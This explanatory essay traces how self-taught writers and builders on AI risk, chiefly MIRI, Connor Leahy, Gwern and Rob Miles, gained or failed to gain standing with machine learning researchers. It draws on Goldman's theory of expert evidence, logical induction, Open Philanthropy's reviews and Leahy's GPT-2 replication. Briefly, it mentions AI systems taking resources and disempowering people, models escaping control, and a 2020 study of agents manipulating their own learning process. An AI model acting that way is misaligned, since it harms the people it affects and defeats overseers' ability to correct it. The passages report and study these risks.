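# How self-taught writers and builders on AI risk gained standing among machine learning researchers

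## Who the outsiders were and how researchers judge an unknown speaker

Since about 2000, a small number of people have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, a danger called existential risk. Some of the best known have no doctorate or academic post. They largely taught themselves machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

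Machine learning researchers, the people who publish or build in the field from inside universities and companies, run software that some of these outsiders wrote. They read or recommend work that others published, but have paid much less attention to the rest. "Standing" here means how far researchers use or cite a person's work, hire or work with them, or take them seriously. It doesn't require agreement, since a researcher may use someone's program every day and still think that person's fears of extinction are silly.

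### Four people and their schooling

The first of these outsiders was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 (some biographies give 2001) co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which relied mainly on argument and its own mathematics. He never attended college, as the science journalist John Horgan notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and he also skipped high school, according to the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. At some parties, he tells strangers that he is a decision theorist, someone who studies what makes a choice rational. The short biography in Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives his main concern as "Friendly AI", particularly a theory of AI systems that could rewrite their own code while keeping their preferences intact.

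Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, which the interviewer in Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* introduces as a collective of AI researchers. He studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich from 2017 to 2020, though Imagination in Action's profile *Connor Leahy* mentions no degree. Toward the end of that time he also had a research job at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, so "self-taught" describes him only roughly. In 2021 he founded Conjecture, an alignment startup, and by 2026 PrometheusRoot's *Connor Leahy* also listed him as US director of ControlAI, which works on AI policy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he warned that resources and energy help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system pursuing one "will disempower any other intelligent things" in its way.

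Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American freelance writer. He finished college but dropped out of computer science because he found the Java curriculum "excruciatingly boring and painful", he said in *Gwern*, a 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He later learned piecemeal. The online courses he lists in *About Gwern* include statistics and data analysis, which he finished, and probabilistic graphical models, which he abandoned because he couldn't handle the material. He also spent about $3,800 on parts for a home computer with two graphics processors, the chips people use to train neural networks.

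Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, has the most conventional education of the four. He studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, according to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show. He dropped out of a PhD in 2011, according to the interviewer Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He is self-taught only in that he learned AI safety without a degree or job in the field.

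None of the four has a doctorate, so the lack of one cannot explain why researchers took up the work of Leahy, Miles and Gwern more readily than Yudkowsky's. Other schooling may explain part of the difference. Yudkowsky has the least of the group, and even an unfinished computer science course can teach people how the field talks and what it respects, which may well have helped Leahy and Miles. It is a poor explanation for Gwern, because readers cannot check the education of someone who writes under a pseudonym. Gwern considers this the main benefit of anonymity, because with no biography for readers to dismiss, "you get a hearing at all".

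Distance from MIRI doesn't explain the difference either. Gwern lists MIRI among the organisations he worked for, published in or consulted for in 2012 and 2013. Miles has helped MIRI communicate its research, according to the introduction to Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021).

### What researchers build and what they reward

Much of this history concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a very long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random. In training, a program feeds the network a stretch of real text, and the network computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable.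 It repeats this over billions of words.

The training error measures how bad the network's predictions were. If the network gave the correct word a probability *p*, its error on that word is −ln *p*. A probability of 1/2 gives an error of 0.69, 1/4 gives 1.39, and 1 gives zero. The model's error is the average over all the words. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of that average. An average error of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the figure for text not seen in training, since a model can do well on familiar text by memorising it.

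Such a number is useful to an outsider because anyone with the model and the test text can recompute it. The result is the same whether a professor or a student working at home trained the network.

People can gain standing in machine learning in several ways, most of which do not formally require a degree. Conferences matter more than journals, and reviewers at the largest ones read submissions without the authors' names. Researchers also notice code they can use and scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Employers look at these things too. In an advertisement in the notes to Gwern's interview, the trading firm Jane Street tells applicants for machine learning internships that they can stand out by entering its contest on Kaggle, a website for public prediction competitions.

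Niklas Muennighoff, now a doctoral student at Stanford, earned his first degree in business administration. According to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Niklas Muennighoff*, he led 23 researchers in building an open language model. He also led the creation of MTEB, an evaluation program used by OpenAI and Google and downloaded over a million times in 2024.

These habits have drawbacks. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor, and Gwern saw people on Twitter dismiss it because it was "not even state-of-the-art", meaning other systems scored higher on benchmarks. He thought they had missed the important result, which was how much the model had improved from size alone. Miles suspects that people cite the highest-status source they can get away with, such as a book, when they really learned the idea from a video or a blog post. If he is right, citation counts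 understate the influence of people like him. He went ahead with YouTube knowing it meant taking "a bit of a status hit".

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Suppose a stranger called Dana, with no degree and no employer in the field, posts two warnings about a newly released language model. She first warns that the model memorised private medical records during training and will reproduce them if a user types a certain kind of request. She also warns that later models of the same design will escape human control. The developer denies both claims. A journalist and a machine learning researcher read the exchange.

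The journalist faces what the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), calls the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and the listener has no opinions of her own in the field to help her choose between them. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence she could still have for trusting one more than the other: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

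Arguments are of limited help to the journalist because she cannot tell whether many of Dana's statements are true. Goldman calls such statements *esoteric*. The journalist can still watch how the dispute goes. If Dana rebuts each of the developer's points and the developer never rebuts any of hers, that is some sign that Dana knows more. Goldman treats this sign with caution, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also seem quick and confident.

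Counting supporters is worse than it looks. Say that forty accounts repeat Dana's first warning. Call the warning H, and let X and Y be Dana and one of the forty. By Bayes' rule, the strength of their combined testimony is

P(X and Y believe H | H) / P(X and Y believe H | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

If Dana would believe H with probability 0.8 were it true and 0.4 were it false, the first factor is 2, and her word should double the journalist's odds on H. If Y repeats whatever Dana believes, the second factor is 1, and Y adds nothing. The same goes for the other thirty-nine. Had Y tested the model separately, with the same reliability as Dana, the product would be 4. A follower who only sometimes copies Dana also adds nothing, as long as he is as likely to copy her when she is wrong as when she is right. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts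 disagree*, accepts that siding with the more numerous group is often a bad idea, but he denies that the principle behind this argument holds in general and thinks Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Even so, the simple case is a reason to ask, when many members of one online community voice the same fear, how many of them reached it independently.

Goldman counts credentials as another form of agreement, since an examiner who awards a degree vouches that the candidate has mastered what the examiner considers fundamental. By this reasoning, a job offer or a citation from a respected researcher could vouch for Dana much as a degree would have. Interests can count against both the developer, who has a product to protect, and Dana, who may have donors or a following that likes alarming news. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored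 studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track record is perhaps the best evidence of all, and he explains how a novice can use it. Only someone who knows astronomy can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there can find out by looking up. A novice can therefore check an expert's old predictions once their dates have passed, without learning any astronomy. If Dana had posted dated yes-or-no predictions about whether six earlier models would leak records, and had got all six right, someone tossing a coin would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of matching her. A correct answer is even stronger evidence when the question has countless possible answers. Goldman's example is the series of steps that will land a spaceship on the moon, which nobody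 finds by luck. A request that really does make the model recite medical records is the same kind of evidence.

The researcher is better placed than the journalist to judge Dana's first warning. She can compare Dana's claims with what she already knows, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration, or she can type the request and see what comes out. Her advantage shrinks with the second warning, because no test she can run now will settle whether later models escape control. If the prediction ever becomes plainly true, it will be too late to act on it. She therefore has to judge the speaker, and the obvious evidence is how Dana did with the first warning. Whether she *should* rely on that depends on how much the two questions have in common. Goldman's paper concerns what ought to persuade people. Finding out what does persuade them takes surveys of researchers and experiments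 on source credibility.

### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish *interactional* from *contributory* expertise, which helps separate the explainers in this history from the builders. Interactional expertise is enough to discuss a science with its practitioners in a way that interests them, while contributory expertise is enough to add to the science itself. A sociologist who studies physicists, for example, starts with no expertise in physics. After enough time among them, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise but seldom reaches contributory expertise.

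Reading alone doesn't get a person to the interactional level. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on a later book by the pair, places several grades of knowledge below it. The first is "beer-mat" knowledge, like knowing how a bishop moves without being a chess player. Next come popular understanding and then knowledge from a field's own papers, which can leave a reader unaware of what people in the field think is important.

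If Dana found the leak by training and probing models herself, she has contributory expertise, at least on memorisation. If she can only discuss that work competently with the people who did it, her expertise is interactional. She might then be an excellent guide to their findings but a doubtful judge of whether they are right, though how doubtful is disputed. Collins and Evans think peer review calls for interactional expertise, but their reviewer in Physics World would sooner trust a physicist from a neighbouring field to referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who had learned to talk like a specialist.

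Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Collins and Evans write of "experience-based experts", and their main case is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills there. The farmers knew how their sheep and the rainwater behaved on that ground, and in some respects their contributory expertise exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were still reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better with a go-between who could put their knowledge in terms familiar to the scientists, and they mention American AIDS activists who learned the language of clinical trials for themselves. An outsider in machine learning has an easier time than the farmers, whose knowledge was in their heads, in one respect, because a researcher can download Dana's program and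 run it without ever talking to her.

Collins and Evans also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. By that standard, Dana's skill with leaky models would not make her an expert on the loss of human control, the subject of her second warning. The researcher's publications would not make the researcher an expert on it either, unless forecasting what future systems will do is part of machine learning, and people disagree about whether it is.

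### Signals that are hard to fake

Economists and biologists call a display a *costly signal* when it is much more expensive for someone who lacks the quality on show than for someone who has it. For the signal to separate the two groups, the reward for being believed must lie between the two costs:

cost to the competent < reward < cost to the incompetent.

Dana spends three days writing a short program that extracts the records, then publishes it. Someone who knew nothing about language models might need a year to write it, and would have become competent by the end. If a hearing from researchers is worth a month's work to either of them, only Dana will write the program. Both could adopt a confident tone without effort, so readers can't use tone to judge competence.

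A degree is a costly signal too. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he saw no reason to doubt economists who say college has mostly become a positional good, meaning that its value lies in having more of it than other people. Gwern considers the affiliations and life history that readers ask for "almost entirely useless" for predicting anything about a person. Both may be right, but busy researchers would still need some other way to decide which strangers to read.

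The substitute works best when it is hard to produce and easy to check. Dana's program meets both conditions, since running it takes minutes. A long mathematical argument about future AI systems may have taken far more effort to write, but a reader must spend days on it before learning whether the work was competent, and most readers won't. However, a competent person would need about three days to write Dana's program whether they were right or wrong about the second warning, so the researcher cannot tell from the program whether Dana is right about it.

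## MIRI's route through argument and its own mathematics

MIRI did years of technical work but produced very little that a machine learning researcher could download and run. Its founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into this assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in existential risk and in clear reasoning, and began full-time technical research only in 2013.

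MIRI's best-known argument is much the same as Leahy's later warning about resources. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) briefly argues that artificial agents would not share humanity's evolutionary history, so there is no reason to expect them to lust after power, but that a superintelligent agent would still by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. The content of the warning therefore can't explain why researchers saw Leahy and MIRI differently.

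A researcher could accept each step of the argument and still have nothing to measure, because it concerns agents that pursue goals far more capably than any system did in 2014. The dispute is over whether machine learning would ever produce such agents.

MIRI's mathematics dealt with idealised reasoners. A program that plays Go is separate from the board and reasons only about the board, but a very capable AI system would be part of the world it reasoned about and smaller than that world, and it would have to reason about itself. MIRI wanted precise concepts for reasoners in that position before anyone built one. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a moon landing before anyone had Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

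In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who was then running MIRI, called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By twenty he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and he had learned them.

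MIRI published most of this work on its own website. According to its publication list, it revised some 2015 technical reports the next year for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities) or for an ethics workshop at a larger AI conference. People who trained neural networks did not look for new ideas in these places.

### Logical induction

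Of MIRI's results, logical induction did the most for its technical reputation. Five of its researchers released it in 2016, and it addresses a gap in probability theory.

Suppose someone asks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't calculated it should say there is about a one in ten chance. Ordinary probability theory forbids that answer. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If the digit is in fact a 7, then in formal logic every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. So

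1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(the digit is a 7) ≤ 1,

and a reasoner who obeys the law must already be certain. The theory leaves room for doubt about a coin toss but none for doubt about a sum that nobody has finished.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed to solve this by treating probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements.

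The customers in this market are computer programs called "traders". Each day a trader places orders that depend on the prices so far. The paper covers all traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Say that a trader buys three shares of one statement at 40 cents and sells two shares of another at 30 cents. It has spent 60 cents. Whether that was wise depends on which statements are true, and the theorem-prover may not have settled that yet. The paper therefore values the trader's holdings in every "world" W, where a world is any assignment of true and false that fits what the theorem-prover has established by day *n*. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the daily trades, the running total on day *n* is

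W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

A trader exploits the market if these totals, taken over all days and all worlds still possible, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it can gain without limit while risking only a fixed sum. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

The digits of π show how the rule shapes beliefs. Imagine that the market charged 50 cents for "the *n*th digit is a 7", whatever *n* was. A simple program could sell one such share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle that digit, and then sell a share in a later one. It would keep 50 cents whenever the digit was not a 7 and lose 50 cents whenever it was. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the average gain per share would be

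0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.40,

and the winnings would grow forever. To escape this, the prices have to approach 10 cents, at least if no fast method predicts the digits any better. A price that swung between 30 and 60 cents forever would be exploitable too, by a program that bought low and sold high, so every price must eventually settle down.

It isn't obvious that prices this good exist, because there are infinitely many traders to defend against. The proof first merges them into one trader, the "trading firm". Each member gets a limited budget, and each member's share of the firm's activity is half the previous member's, so their total possible losses are finite. If any member could exploit the market, the firm could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

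The algorithm then only has to beat the firm. On day *n* it looks for prices at which the firm's trades that day would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Such prices always exist, because the paper requires orders to change smoothly with price. If a trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The firm's total winnings can therefore never pass

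1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

So the firm does not exploit the market, which means that none of its members does.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. For example, a logical inductor's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and it trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, relates the rule to a classic defence of probability theory, which holds that rational beliefs are those no bookmaker can turn into a sure loss. That standard is too strict, because a bookmaker can win just by knowing a logical fact the reasoner hasn't worked out. A reasoner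 can meet it if the bookmakers are restricted to fast programs.

None of this gave machine learning researchers a usable program. The algorithm finds each day's prices by listing possible sets of prices until it reaches one that works, and it has to take more traders into account every day. There is also no computable formula for how long the price of a provable statement takes to come within, say, a cent of $1. If there were, a program could use it to decide whether any given statement was provable, which logicians showed in the 1930s to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues called their own account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

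Checking the logical induction result means reading proofs in a paper of more than 120 pages. A researcher who read them would understand reasoning under uncertainty better but couldn't immediately train a better network. Soares agreed that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and said they weren't supposed to. He valued it because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down even an impractical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

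### Open Philanthropy's reviews

A non-mathematician can't easily judge whether this work was good. The closest thing to an external test came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that treats AI risk as one of its main causes, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. MIRI sent three finished papers, one unpublished draft, and logical induction, which it hadn't yet written up.

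Open Philanthropy assigned two of its four technical advisers to read each of the four written works. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a whole day to compare impressions.

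Logical induction went through little of this process. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential at the time, so no external reviewer saw it. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after hearing it presented in person.

The overall verdict on the grant page, which gives no numerical scores, was that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof-checking software, which had appeared at a theorem-proving conference. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Reviewers of the unpublished draft disagreed sharply.

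Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison is harsh, since the four written works have seven authors between them. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done.

Most of them also didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making advanced AI safe, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. This criticism has held up, since the language models that have come to dominate the field use deep learning.

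Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant was its largest up to then. Much of the case for the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else paid attention to it, and wanted some people in the field to look for ways that standard approaches could go wrong.

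On the same page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it believed MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It also thought some had avoided safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. This complaint matters more for MIRI's standing than the comparison with a student. The page offers no survey or named cases, so the complaint reflects the impressions of a few well-connected people, though they were sympathetic to MIRI's cause and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

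MIRI had predicted the result. Before the reviews, it told Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had gone well. If MIRI was right, the reviews were poor evidence of the work's quality, because reviewers were about as likely to be unimpressed by good work as by bad. But that would also mean that busy outsiders, the people whose respect MIRI lacked, had no quick way to find out whether its work was good.

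In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) called the reviews "a very valuable record" of how experts responded to MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy published part of that record, the reviews of the three finished papers, as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

A year later, Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI after a machine learning researcher gave logical induction a very positive review. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) does not name the researcher but describes them as interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had found nobody else with comparable qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as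 before.

Open Philanthropy had another reason besides the review. By then it had made several other grants in AI safety, and it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

Goldman would call this an appraisal by a third party. The funder couldn't judge the mathematics, so it relied on someone who could, and it was persuaded largely by that person's reputation. In February 2019 it granted another $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2019). But because the reviewer was anonymous, other machine learning researchers couldn't weigh the endorsement or ask the reviewer about it.

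### Keeping research private

In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default" rather than using this success to attract more such readers. Most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them.

By then MIRI had a new programme, begun in 2017, that involved more programming and less pure mathematics. Soares described part of it as a search for entirely new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a program finds good solutions. He wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains neural networks, and it had to be transparent from the start. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with logicians. Soares conceded that the work would not be used to sort cat pictures any time soon, and he expected most people outside MIRI to find it academically interesting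 but of no practical interest.

Soares gave several reasons for the secrecy. The most distinctive was that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. His example of an insight that was safe to share was interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation and makes computers more reliable but no faster. His contrasting example was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. He couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would have. He also reported that researchers, himself included, had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and that they thought more freely once they knew their ideas would stay private.

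The argument makes sense if MIRI really was close to insights that powerful, but outsiders could not check whether it was. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, since potential recruits and donors would see less of the work and researchers elsewhere could give less feedback. He thought faster progress would more than make up for these drawbacks.

He was not trying to protect his standing with machine learning researchers. He wrote that MIRI's focus "isn't on shifting the field of ML toward taking AGI safety more seriously". He thought that plenty of others were doing outreach and that ideas spread by themselves once they were clear enough. In his account, scientists had begun to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it stopped talking nonsense, "perhaps because the respectable scientists and engineers in the field can smell nonsense". His model was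 the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism. Few people needed to read them, because James Clerk Maxwell later reduced them to a few equations.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem, or a flawed theory. Because the work was private, people outside MIRI couldn't help him find out or learn from the failure in any detail.

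It was an unusually frank admission for an organisation that relied on donations and had spent just over $7.4 million that year. It applied only to the programme begun in 2017. MIRI's researchers had continued to publish some theoretical work, such as Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoners whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, had written an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with methods much closer to ordinary machine learning.

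### From research to a call for a halt

By 2023, MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone, inside or outside the institute, would solve alignment in time. They had more hope of persuading governments to stop AI development. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. By December 2024, MIRI had a team working on the technical side of governance and was doing much less alignment research than before, as a member of its communications staff explained in reply to a forum post by Roko (2024).

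Part of MIRI's explanation for this turn fits badly with Soares's theory of how ideas spread. MIRI's leaders had noticed that people, including some in machine learning, were taking extinction more seriously. Among the causes, they described public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both eminent machine learning researchers, as seemingly "pivotal". MIRI had been making the argument for about 20 years by then, and the field appears to have paid closer attention when two of its own leaders made it.

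In a footnote to the same announcement, MIRI staff member Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still what MIRI did best. She wanted stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists and decision makers in AI companies, rather than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from building consensus among researchers than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

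The most visible product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues for an international halt and is written for people with no technical background. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who also does machine learning research, called it the most important book of the decade. Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, praised most of it on the forum LessWrong as an introduction to the risk for general readers, but he wasn't persuaded by the thesis in its title and thought its recommendations were poor. Both men had been worried about AI long before the book came out, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider field thought of it.

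### Competence, subject, venue or secrecy

MIRI made arguments, but it also had technical skill, as the builders did. It published theorems, and at least one outstanding machine learning researcher admired them.

The reviewers of 2016 had complete papers to read and were unimpressed two years before the non-disclosure policy began, so secrecy does not explain the original problem. The policy probably did harm afterwards by ruling out another favourable surprise like the one in 2017.

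Venue mattered less than it first seems. An obscure venue hurts good work because the right people never read it, but Open Philanthropy sent the papers to qualified readers for detailed review, and most were still unimpressed. Soares had a subtler complaint, that no venue in AI would publish a paper whose main claim was that its authors had been confused about something and now were less so. Such claims tend to sound obvious once stated. He apologised that the papers he wrote for academic publication explained poorly what he had been confused about, which suggests that some of the difficulty was in the writing.

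The evidence on MIRI's competence is mixed. The comparison with a graduate student was damaging, and Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning, apart from one recent hire, Jessica Taylor. The proof-checking paper and logical induction showed real skill in logic, but a machine learning researcher had no particular reason to count that as skill in machine learning.

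The remaining explanation, the subject of the research, seems to be the most important. Logical induction is the best test of this because the other explanations mostly don't apply to it. The work was public, its proofs could be checked, and it had an admirer in the field. Machine learning researchers still had no use for it, as Soares acknowledged. The advisers' firmest criticism in 2016 was also about relevance to deep learning.

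In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, focused on machine learning, which could have tested this directly. Open Philanthropy's reviewers found too little work on it to assess, and in 2017 MIRI instead began a programme to look for an alternative to gradient descent.

One small piece of evidence comes from a subject closer to machine learning itself. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a research associate of MIRI, worked with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind on a paper about agents that learn what to aim for while they act. The paper showed how such an agent can manipulate its own learning process, and set out conditions under which it cannot. Armstrong's association with MIRI evidently didn't deter the three DeepMind researchers, but he was hardly an outsider, since he also had a post at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

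## Connor Leahy's 2019 copy of GPT-2

The year after MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, the AI company OpenAI withheld part of its own. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it would not release the full model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It published a paper on the design and released a version about a thirteenth of the size, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's parameters.

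OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to keep their number small at first, to give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems. In May it released the next larger version, with 345 million parameters.

On 6 June Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he wrote that he had taught himself everything he knew about machine learning in his free time. He said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a companion essay of about 11,000 words, he gave his reasons for releasing it and asked anyone who disagreed to get in touch.

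### Building the copy

Leahy spent about 200 hours on the copy, mostly in April and May, working in a university computer lab with an old laptop. He had never worked with the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, or with TPUs, the chips Google makes for neural networks. Cloud services cost him between 600 and 800 euros, much of it for downloading and processing the training text.

Leahy got the computing power, the most expensive part of the project, for free through a Google programme that lent TPUs to researchers. Whenever he ran short, he mentioned it casually to the staff, who usually gave him more. They asked for no formal qualifications. He did have one institutional tie, a project at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry that used the same chips to recognise features in images of neurons. The final training run took about a week, with interruptions, on a cluster that he believed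 was more powerful than OpenAI's.

Much of the work was debugging. According to Google's documentation, one function could accept a list of several TPUs, but Leahy's program ran on one TPU and crashed on two. After hours of looking for a mistake in his own code, he read Google's and found that nobody had written the feature.

Leahy couldn't copy OpenAI's training method exactly, partly because OpenAI hadn't published all of it. He had to guess how the size of the training steps changed over time and how OpenAI had used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less. He also replaced Adam, a common rule for turning errors into parameter changes, with Adafactor, which needs less memory. Adam stores extra numbers for every parameter, and he couldn't make it fit in the chips' memory. His training text came from newer Reddit links than OpenAI's,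 and it was his own idea to feed the model only longer documents 70% of the time.

### Reading the perplexities

Leahy at first assumed his model was as good as GPT-2 because he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and his code closely followed the paper. He didn't check. A week later, in *Addendum* (2019), he admitted to "several rookie mistakes". He had let training text mix with the text he used for testing, so the model could score well on passages it had already been trained on. He had also used metrics whose math he didn't understand, and the sample texts he had posted came from a version of the model about halfway through training.

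OpenAI helped him get reliable figures. The table gives them as perplexities, where lower is better, beside two sets of results from the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019).

| | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | PTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (as Leahy quotes it) | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
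| Best system before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 99.8 | 46.54 |
| Leahy's copy | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

WikiText2 consists of Wikipedia articles, and PTB (the Penn Treebank) consists of newspaper text. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which a person needs at least 50 words or word fragments of context to predict correctly.

Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct word. "Typically" here means the geometric mean. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that gives 1/4 to both. On LAMBADA the results were

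GPT-2: 1 / 8.63 = 11.6%

Leahy's copy: 1 / 109.47 = 0.9%.

GPT-2's perplexity in predicting the last word of LAMBADA passages was about 9, equivalent to choosing among nine equally likely words. The copy's was 109, or 12.7 times as high. Its perplexity was 5.5 times GPT-2's on PTB and 2.3 times on WikiText2. Since predicting the last word in LAMBADA depends on distant context, the copy was probably especially bad at using such context.

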